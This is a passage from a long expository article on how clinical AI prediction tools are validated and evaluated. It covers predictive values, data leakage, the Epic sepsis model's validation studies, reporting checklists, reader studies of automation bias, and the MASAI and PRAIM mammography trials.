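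If 200 of 1,000 patients have a condition, a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% produces 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 67%. If only 20 have it, the tool produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and the PPV drops to 14%. A tool that works well in intensive care could therefore produce mostly false alerts on an ordinary ward, where the condition is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity were the same in both places. Often they aren't, because the patients differ in other ways too.

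The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who don't have the condition, rises instead, from 95% to 99.5% in this example. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 98% of all patients in the second group didn't have the condition.

### Internal validation

Internal validation estimates how much less accurate a model will be in new, similar patients than in the sample used to develop it. Accuracy drops because the model has partly learned patterns that occurred in that sample by chance.

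The simplest method is to split the data at random, build the model on one part and test it on the other. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, generally advise against this. They used the records of 20,207 trauma patients to build models that predicted death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. Models built on small samples had AUCs from 0.7 to almost 1 when tested on the same patients used to build them. Setting aside 30% of a small sample for testing gave results that still varied widely and were too low on average, because it left too few patients to build a good model and too few to test it. Developers can also repeat the split until they get a result they like.

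In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the patients into, say, ten groups, build a model on nine and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until each group has been the test group once, and average the results. They then build the final model on all the data.

Bootstrapping also uses all the data. The developers build the model on all their patients and measure its AUC. They then draw a new sample of the same size from those patients, allowing the same patient to be drawn more than once, and build a second model on it in the same way. The second model usually does better on its own sample than on the original patients, and the difference estimates the optimism. After about 500 repetitions, they subtract the average optimism from the original AUC. If the AUC was 0.85 and the average optimism was 0.04, they would report 0.81. In the trauma experiment, bootstrapping gave the estimate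 closest to the model's performance in the full data.

Developers who have data from several places can go further by leaving out one place at a time, building the model on the rest and testing it on the place left out. ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which covid patients will get worse, was tested this way with 74,944 patients in nine British regions, and the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. This would presumably count as internal validation under GRASP, though it is probably better evidence than a single small external study.

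### External validation and data leakage

Models usually perform worse in external validation, whether the new patients differ in time, place or type (children, say, for a model built on adults). Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in new patients. About a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike and so harder to rank by risk. The rest presumably came from overfitting and real differences between the settings.

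A model's performance in one external test is a poor guide to its performance in the next. Researchers tested a model of covid deaths in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was a respectable 0.77, but only 65 patients died for every 100 deaths predicted, and the calibration slope was 0.50. In a new setting, the AUC could plausibly be between 0.63 and 0.87, and the number of deaths between a quarter of the number predicted and nearly twice that number. This is why Van Calster and colleagues say that no model is ever truly validated, and why Collins and colleagues call the label "validated" unhelpful and arguably misleading.

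Data leakage can inflate results in either kind of validation. It happens when developers build or test a model with information that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, if one X-ray of a patient is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model may do well on the second because it was trained on the first. Leakage is less obvious when a predictor enters the record only after a doctor has begun to suspect the disease.

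A model can also rely on shortcuts that exist only in the data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep learning model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.78 on a random test set. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The model had apparently learned to recognize circumstances associated with fractures. A random split could not have exposed this, because the training and test data came from the same hospitals and scanners.

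### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its early symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a model that regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Epic developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them used the model.

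That year researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the main results. The study retrospectively covered about 38,500 hospitalisations at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the hospital's cut-off, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%, PPV 12%).

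Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%. The choice of cut-off also doesn't affect the AUC, which is calculated across all cut-offs.

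Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The researchers had cited the same patients as evidence against the model, since they were only 7% of those with sepsis. Both descriptions are fair. Staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 hospitalisations to find each of these patients, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work each response takes and how much earlier treatment helps.

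Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

The timing of predictions mattered even more. A later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found an AUC of 0.87 when it included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when it included only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when it included only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was relying on tests and treatments ordered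 by doctors who already suspected sepsis. This leakage would make the model look better at detecting sepsis than it was.

Other hospitals also got poor results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, its positive predictive value was 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Its negative predictive value was 97.7%, but alerts issued at random would have achieved 98%. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, the places where a good warning might help most.

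Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. They left out predictions made after a patient met the criteria for sepsis. To compare the sites, they set each site's cut-off so that the model would catch 60% of cases.

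| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off score | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The second version is clearly better than the first, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14% on the same patients. Even when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the new version had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. But it still gave roughly three to seven false alarms for each correct one, and no single cut-off would have suited all four sites. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

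The results also leave out some of the patients who became ill fastest. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Even for one model in one group of patients, the AUC depends on how researchers define the outcome. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model on 198,494 encounters in the Boston area without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They also note that a score of 60 on the model's scale of 0 to 100 doesn't mean a 60% risk,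 though people could easily assume it does.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in 31,951 hospitalisations. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. Checking every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and a PPV of about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. The hourly method is closer to what a ward nurse experiences. The hospitals had not retrained the model, which may partly explain the poor result. With retrained versions, Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 over an eight-hour window, and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours.

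By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Why counting validations misleads

External validation is still uncommon. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) mapped 705 studies that adapted foundation models (large models trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks) to medical images. Only 173 (24.5%) had independent external validation, and 10 (1.4%) reported anything on calibration or uncertainty. The search ran from 2020 to August 2026, so the studies are recent, but they cover only one branch of medical AI.

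The share of models counted as externally validated depends on how researchers define "external." *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of seven models for peritonitis in dialysis patients, found external validation for one model (14%) under a strict definition and three (43%) under a looser one. None of the seven had complete calibration results.

Many existing validations are too small. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. A study of 1,000 patients in which 2% have the condition has only 20, so its AUC estimate could be much too high or too low. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, a review of models that predict heart damage from a type of cancer drug, found that only seven models had external validation, and most samples were small.

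Several validations may also provide little more evidence than one. If three teaching hospitals with similar patients, scanners and record systems test a model, they may all repeat the same mistake, such as including predictions made after treatment has started. GRASP would count these as three external validations. A small rural hospital would learn more from one test at a similar hospital.

Publication practices make the count of external validations even more misleading. Collins and colleagues are certain that favourable external validations are more likely to be published, because journals prefer new models and developers have little reason to report that their own models have failed. Some journals require an external validation in every paper that introduces a model. Van Calster and colleagues worry that this encourages developers to pick a single setting where the model does well.

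The first Epic model gave reason to doubt vendors' validation of their own models, but such validation can be accurate. For the second version, Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92. Nobody could tell from Epic's own figures that the second version's would hold up and the first's wouldn't.

### What PROBAST+AI and TRIPOD+AI add

PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a prediction study's results can be trusted. It has 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how researchers evaluated it, grouped into four domains (patients and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis). *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool, explains that reviewers answer each question on a scale from yes to no, or record that there is no information. For an evaluation,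 "no" or "probably no" to any question in a domain points to a high risk of bias in that domain.

Some of the PROBAST+AI questions directly address the problems with the first Epic model. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, another review that used PROBAST+AI, reviewers check whether the predictors would be available when the model is meant to be used, how and when researchers measured the outcome, and whether there was a risk of data leakage. A GRASP grader could reasonably use PROBAST+AI to decide which validations should count.

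*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report, replacing a 2015 version. A paper can meet every item and still show that its model is useless, but reviewers can't properly judge the risk of bias without this information. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, kept the older PROBAST tool for this reason. Many of the papers it reviewed reported so little about leakage, calibration and cut-offs that ratings under the newer tool would have reflected missing information more than proven bias.

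Neither instrument grades a tool. PROBAST+AI rates the studies, so someone still has to decide what a mix of good and bad studies shows about the tool.

### Why language models don't fit the scheme

Researchers can distinguish internal from external validation only if they know which patients the developers used, and with a language model they usually don't. Its training data may include a large part of the public internet, and few outsiders can check whether a set of exam questions or published cases was included. A test set from a hospital on another continent is external by location, but if it was online before the model's training ended, the training data may have included the answers.

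REFINE, a reporting checklist for studies of language models and other foundation models, asks researchers to state when a dataset became public and when the model's training data ended. It also asks them to confirm that they didn't use the test cases to improve the prompt, the written instructions given to the model. Even if a study used private records that were certainly not in the model's training data, trying twenty prompts on those records and reporting only the best result would inflate the measured performance, in much the same way as when a developer keeps splitting the data until the numbers look good.

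A benchmark score also measures something different from an AUC. If a model answers 90% of medical exam questions correctly, a hospital can't convert that score into a predictive value for its own patients, because the exam writers chose the mix of questions and it doesn't reflect the prevalence of disease in a patient population. If the model gives answers without probabilities, the hospital can't check its calibration either.

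REFINE also calls for the exact model version and the results of repeated runs, because companies replace their models and a language model's answers vary from run to run. For a language model, the closest equivalent to external validation would probably be a test on a hospital's own recent, unpublished records, with the model version and prompt fixed in advance.

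## Usability and potential effect: studies before full use

Validation shows how often a tool's predictions are right, but not whether a busy doctor can find and understand them on the screen, or whether acting on them would help the patient. Researchers can study both questions before a hospital fully adopts a tool, and GRASP puts the results in phase B, as evidence of usability or potential effect. Both kinds of study are scarce, and Khalifa and colleagues kept phase B partly to encourage more of them.

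### Watching clinicians use a tool

In a think-aloud session, a clinician carries out a task with the software while saying what they are looking for, what they expect to happen and what confuses them. A researcher records their voice and the screen. Some researchers ask for the commentary afterwards instead, which avoids disturbing the task but relies on the clinician's memory. The session mainly produces a list of problems, such as a warning that nobody notices because it appears below the medication list.

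Near-live simulation is closer to ordinary work. The clinician goes through a whole patient scenario, sometimes with an actor as the patient, and the researchers record where the software hinders the clinician. A tool that seemed clear in a quiet room may be a nuisance while a patient is describing symptoms.

Researchers also count errors and time each task. They need both figures because a doctor can finish quickly by skipping a step. Repeated sessions show how fast people learn the tool and whether they remember how to use it after a break.

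The System Usability Scale measures users' opinions of a tool. Users rate their agreement with ten statements, half favourable and half unfavourable, from 1 to 5. A favourable statement scores the rating minus 1, and an unfavourable one scores 5 minus the rating. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. For example, a doctor who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gives the tool a score of 75. The average score across many kinds of products is about 68.

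Usability studies are usually small. Groups as small as those that tested the Centor score can find a confusing button, but they cannot show that serious mistakes are rare. If none of ten users makes a serious mistake, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in four.

### Net benefit

The simplest estimate of potential effect starts from a tool's accuracy and asks whether the correct alerts are worth the false ones. The answer depends on the risk at which a doctor and patient would choose to act. If they would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer but not below it, they are accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. Net benefit uses this threshold, p, to weigh the false positives:

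Net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a tool flags 170 of 1,000 patients, and 80 of them have the disease while 90 don't. With a threshold of 10%:

Net benefit = 80/1,000 − (90/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07

The tool's net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 70 patients with the disease per 1,000 with no false alarms. This figure is meaningful only when compared with the net benefit of performing a biopsy on everyone or on no one. If 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, performing a biopsy on everyone has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 × (0.1/0.9) = 0. Performing no biopsies also has a net benefit of zero, so the tool is clearly better than either alternative.

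For a cheap and harmless treatment, the threshold might be 2%. If the tool gives only a yes or no, it still flags the same patients, and its net benefit is 0.078. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.082, so the doctor would do slightly better to ignore the tool and treat everyone, although the tool's accuracy hasn't changed. An AUC could not have shown this, but the net benefit calculation still assumes that doctors act on every alert and on nothing else.

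### Decision models and the CHALICE estimate

A decision model simulates what happens to patients under each possible way of managing them. For head injuries, the modeller lists the strategies, such as scanning every child or following a particular rule. Each strategy leads to branches (the child has a bleed or doesn't, the scan finds it or the doctor sends the child home), and each branch has a probability, a cost and an effect on health, usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is one year in full health. The modeller multiplies each branch's cost and health effect by its probability, then adds up the results to get the strategy's average cost and health effect. Because many inputs are uncertain, the modeller then repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times, with values drawn from plausible ranges.

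Such an estimate can depend heavily on its assumptions, as it does for CHALICE, the British head injury rule. Khalifa and colleagues report that a decision model predicted 20% fewer unnecessary scans with no risk to patients' health, assuming that doctors used the rule for every eligible child. They cite several studies for this, including *The cost-effectiveness of diagnostic management strategies for children with minor head injury* (2013), which compared six strategies for the British health service. CHALICE ranked best, although the strategies had broadly similar costs and outcomes. But the paper supported "liberal use of CT scanning", because caring for children whose brain injury gets worse after a delay costs far more than scanning them.

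The CHALICE rule can reduce scanning only in a hospital that now scans more children than the rule recommends. In the ten emergency departments where its developers built it, doctors scanned about 3% of children, while the rule called for scans in 14%. At a children's hospital in Melbourne, doctors had scanned 19% of 1,065 children, and researchers who applied the rule to the records found that it would have raised the figure to 46%. Doctors had observed many of the unscanned children or sent them home with instructions. Of the 303 children who met the rule's criteria but had no scan at first, five came back and had one. Four of those scans were abnormal, but none of the children needed surgery.

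A later model, in Dalziel, Cheek and colleagues' *A cost-effectiveness analysis comparing clinical decision rules PECARN, CATCH, and CHALICE* (2018), used data on 18,913 children from ten hospitals in Australia and New Zealand. In the model, usual care was cheaper and more effective than any of the three rules. Usual care cost an average of 6,390 Australian dollars per child, compared with 6,423 for CHALICE. The difference in health between the two was less than 0.001 QALYs, or under nine hours in full health, and usual care beat CHALICE on both cost and health in only 61% of 1,000 simulations. These results give those hospitals little reason to adopt a rule, but they are weak evidence that CHALICE would do harm.

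None of these models could show whether doctors would follow the rule. Modellers had predicted that PECARN would lead to fewer radiation-induced cancers. *Does implementation of the PECARN rules for minor head trauma* found that when a hospital in Beirut adopted PECARN, the share of children scanned went from 21.6% to 18.6%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

### Silent running

A hospital can also test a tool on its current patients without letting it affect them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this silent evaluation and defines it as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not change patient care or the hospital's operations. It is also called a shadow trial or shadow mode.

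*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a typical example from a children's hospital, where a model predicted how long heart patients would stay. For the first six months of 2024, the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions and stored it where clinicians couldn't see it. The researchers then compared the predictions with the actual stays, month by month. Hiding the predictions matters because clinicians who act on a prediction can change the outcome. If a doctor sees a high risk of sepsis and gives antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the warning counts as a false alarm.

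Silent running can reveal faults that don't show up in stored records. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking whether the data arrive in time, how much is missing, how well the model is calibrated, and how often it is run on patients of a kind it wasn't built for. For example, a model that needs a blood result may look excellent on old records, where the result is already filled in, but be useless on a ward where the laboratory takes four hours to return it.

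The main limitation is that no clinician responds to the output. In a British test of software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays, radiologists could not see the results. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* counts this as a safety advantage, since it ruled out automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny. But the researchers therefore couldn't find out how much automation bias would occur if radiologists did see the results.

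Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in the methods and measures used in these studies, and a lack of clear guidance on how to run them. Still, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers software for analysing eye images, lists a silent study as the highest level of evidence for two products, SELENA+ and Medios AI.

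GRASP would presumably class a silent run that reports only accuracy as external validation (phase C). The run becomes evidence of potential effect if the researchers also estimate what using the tool would have changed, for example how many hours earlier a doctor could have started treatment.

### Reader studies and over-reliance

A reader study tests clinicians and software together. Clinicians interpret a set of cases with known answers, with and without AI. The same clinicians may read the cases both ways, usually some weeks apart so that they forget them, or researchers may randomly assign each clinician to read with or without AI. The difference in accuracy estimates what the tool adds. This can be much less than the tool's own accuracy suggests if clinicians ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong.

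*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, recommends that comparisons of clinicians with and without AI measure review time, changed decisions, additional investigations and errors with clinical consequences, as well as accuracy. The recommendation is for live use, but most of these are easy to record in a reader study too. The pressures of real work are harder to reproduce. Readers know that no patient depends on their answer, and the test set often has a far higher proportion of patients with disease than a normal day's list.

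Studies of language-model assistants use the same design with written cases. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians five cases with questions about what to do next for the patient. The physicians were randomly assigned to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 working alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it. The model is now several generations old, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much current assistants would help.

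That trial measured the average effect of mostly good advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, along with ChatGPT recommendations that the physicians were free to ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% on average, and the group with unaltered advice scored 85%. If the whole difference came from the three cases with altered advice, the errors lowered the average score on those cases by about 23 percentage points. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

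The trial was small, and its assistant was wrong half the time, more often than a good product would be. It's hard to say which way this error rate biases the result. Physicians who notice several errors may become suspicious, so rarer errors might be more likely to get through. The trial does show that training and freedom to disagree were not enough to prevent over-reliance, but it had no group without an assistant, so it doesn't show that physicians would be better off without one.

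Physicians marked the answers in both trials. This is slow and expensive, and researchers increasingly use another language model instead. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 healthcare studies that did this. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. If the assistant and the marker learned from the same data, they may share gaps in knowledge, and the marker will then pass the assistant's mistakes. A high score in such a study also doesn't show what a doctor would do with the answer.

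### The first live studies

Before a medical AI tool goes into full use, clinicians normally try it on real patients on a small scale. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting these early studies. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). It covers live use, where the decisions the tool supports affect patients' care, but not silent running.

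The checklist has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. Researchers should describe the clinicians as well as the patients, including how they recruited and trained the clinicians, because the same software may work differently for a consultant and a new nurse. They should give the exact version of the system and report any changes made during the study. They should also report any harm they observed and any significant errors. For the errors, they should give the rate and apparent cause, and say whether anyone could correct them and how they might have affected patients. Other items cover usability and learning curves, which show how performance changes as users gain experience.

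One item covers how often users agreed with the system, why they did not follow its advice and whether the advice changed their minds. Users' reasons for disagreeing matter more than the rate of agreement. If nurses override half of a tool's warnings in the first week and a tenth by the sixth, they may have learned to recognise good warnings or stopped checking. To tell the difference, researchers need to know which warnings were correct.

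DECIDE-AI doesn't require a comparison group. Vasey and colleagues reason that small studies usually can't settle whether a tool is effective, and that the main purpose of such studies is to find problems before a large trial. For the same reason, researchers may improve the software partway through, as long as they do it safely and report it. The experts considered including users' trust in the system but left it out because there is no accepted way to measure it. The omission is understandable in a consensus document, but it leaves a gap, because too much trust was the problem in the experiment with altered advice.

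A poor study can still complete the DECIDE-AI checklist. For example, researchers who never looked at learning curves can satisfy that item by saying so and giving a reason. But DECIDE-AI does cover usability, which other guidance tends to neglect. In *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, Evans, Bryant and colleagues reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating or reporting such tools. Of these, only DECIDE-AI gave any detail on how to evaluate usability.

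### Which evidence should rank higher

Experts persuaded GRASP's developers to rank potential effect above usability. The Centor score supports that ranking, since it is easy to use but in most trials did not reduce antibiotic prescribing.

The case for the old order is that an estimate of benefit may be wrong about how doctors will use a tool. Suppose doctors now scan 200 of every 1,000 children with head injuries, and a rule would drop 80 of those scans and add 40 for children who currently go without. A decision model would predict 160 scans, a fall of 20%. But doctors fear a missed brain injury more than an unnecessary scan, so they might add the 40 scans without dropping the 80, which would bring the total to 240, a rise of 20%. A near-live simulation with a few dozen doctors might well reveal this behaviour, whereas a decision model would include it only if the modeller had thought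 of it.

Usability studies can miss that a satisfied user is being misled. The System Usability Scale includes the statement that the user felt very confident using the system, and agreeing with it raises the score whether or not the confidence was justified. Evans and colleagues note that clinicians may trust an inaccurate prediction if its explanation seems satisfactory. A better-written explanation could therefore raise a tool's usability score while making its errors more dangerous.

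The type of study probably matters more than the order of the two labels. Under the revised rules, a net benefit calculated from old records and a randomised reader study with 92 physicians would presumably both count as potential effect and earn a B2. Only the reader study involved clinicians, so only that study could have detected over-reliance, provided that some of the advice was wrong and the researchers reported those cases separately.

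## Real-world impact: trials and observational studies of tools in use

To put a tool in GRASP's top phase, A, researchers have to compare results in routine care with an estimate of what would have happened without the tool. They base the estimate on other patients, other hospitals or an earlier period. Khalifa and colleagues note that social and technical changes happening at the same time can distort the result.

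### From a correct output to a better outcome

An accurate output helps a patient only if a clinician sees it, believes it and acts on it, and the action works. Suppose clinicians see 80% of a tool's correct alerts, believe 70% of those and act on 80% of the ones they believe, and the treatment helps 25% of the patients who get it. About 11 of every 100 correct alerts would then help a patient.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) counted some of these steps in PRAIM, a German study. A warning appeared if a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. In the group read with AI, the software rated 3,959 examinations highly suspicious. Radiologists saw a warning in 2,233 of them and changed their assessment in 1,077. Clinics then recalled 541 of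 those 1,077 women for more tests and found cancer in 204. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

The later steps can fail too. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies of AI in live use for adult general medicine. In one, a sepsis alert led to earlier antibiotics only when the nurse who received it said they would notify a physician immediately. In another, a Taiwanese trial with 13,631 hospital patients, AI that read heart tracings raised the share of patients newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart from 1.1% to 1.5%. Deaths within 30 days did not change, though treatment may need longer to make a difference.

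### What each design can rule out

| Design | Comparison | Bias it removes | Main bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual randomised trial | Patients assigned at random to care with or without the tool | Systematic differences between the groups | Clinicians who treat both groups may carry over what they learn |
| Cluster randomised trial | Clinicians, wards or clinics assigned at random | The same, and most carry-over | Staff who know their group may select patients differently |
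| Stepped introduction | Sites that have the tool and sites still waiting for it | Fixed differences between sites, and trends that affect all of them | The order of introduction, unless it is random |
| Before-and-after comparison | The same site in two periods | Fixed differences between sites | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Matched cohort | Patients who got the tool and similar patients who didn't | Differences that the researchers measured | Differences that they didn't measure |

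Most of these designs appear in the review by Taj and colleagues. One Taiwanese trial randomised 15,965 individual patients. AI used a heart tracing to estimate each patient's risk of death, and physicians received the results for half of the patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that half died, compared with 4.3% of the rest. Carry-over between the groups was probably small, because physicians can't easily guess the AI's estimate for a patient whose results they didn't receive.

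An American trial randomised 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to receive AI readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs) or not. The teams with AI diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for the other teams. But clinicians knew their group when they decided which patients needed an ECG, so the two groups of patients may have differed.

The non-randomised studies reported larger effects on deaths. When 19 American hospitals introduced a warning system in stages, deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower at hospitals that had it than at those still waiting. The order was not random, and hospitals with better computing or emergency teams may have gone first. After two emergency departments introduced an alert, sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend. The study with the weakest design compared patients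 whose sepsis alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, but clinicians may confirm an alert faster when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is well staffed.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

MASAI, a Swedish trial, is among the strongest studies of any medical AI. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the first results, summarised in ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), the AI group had a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected.

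Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening fails to detect and which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 105,915 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without.

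News coverage presented this as a benefit, with ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reporting a 12% reduction. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the difference amounts to about 11 women. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI was no more than 20% worse than standard reading, a margin set in advance. It did so narrowly, since the interval's upper limit of 18% is just under that margin.

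Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and about 262 without it. Those 76 extra cancers far outnumber the 11 or so interval cancers that AI may have prevented. Some of the others would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused symptoms. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. The trial did not measure deaths. Still, getting results at least roughly as good with 44% less reading is valuable where radiologists are scarce, and it would presumably be enough for GRASP's A1, which counts efficiency.

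PRAIM was larger but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use AI. After statistical adjustment, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The adjustment made a big difference. Before it, detection was only about 8% higher with AI, and recalls were 16% higher. During the study, Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists read the cases the software had tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their old program for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that accounted for which radiologists read each case and whether the software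 had tagged it as normal. When they tested the new method on a sham intervention with a true effect of zero, it estimated an effect of 0.8%. The adjustment therefore seems sound, but the result depends on it far more than a randomised trial's would.

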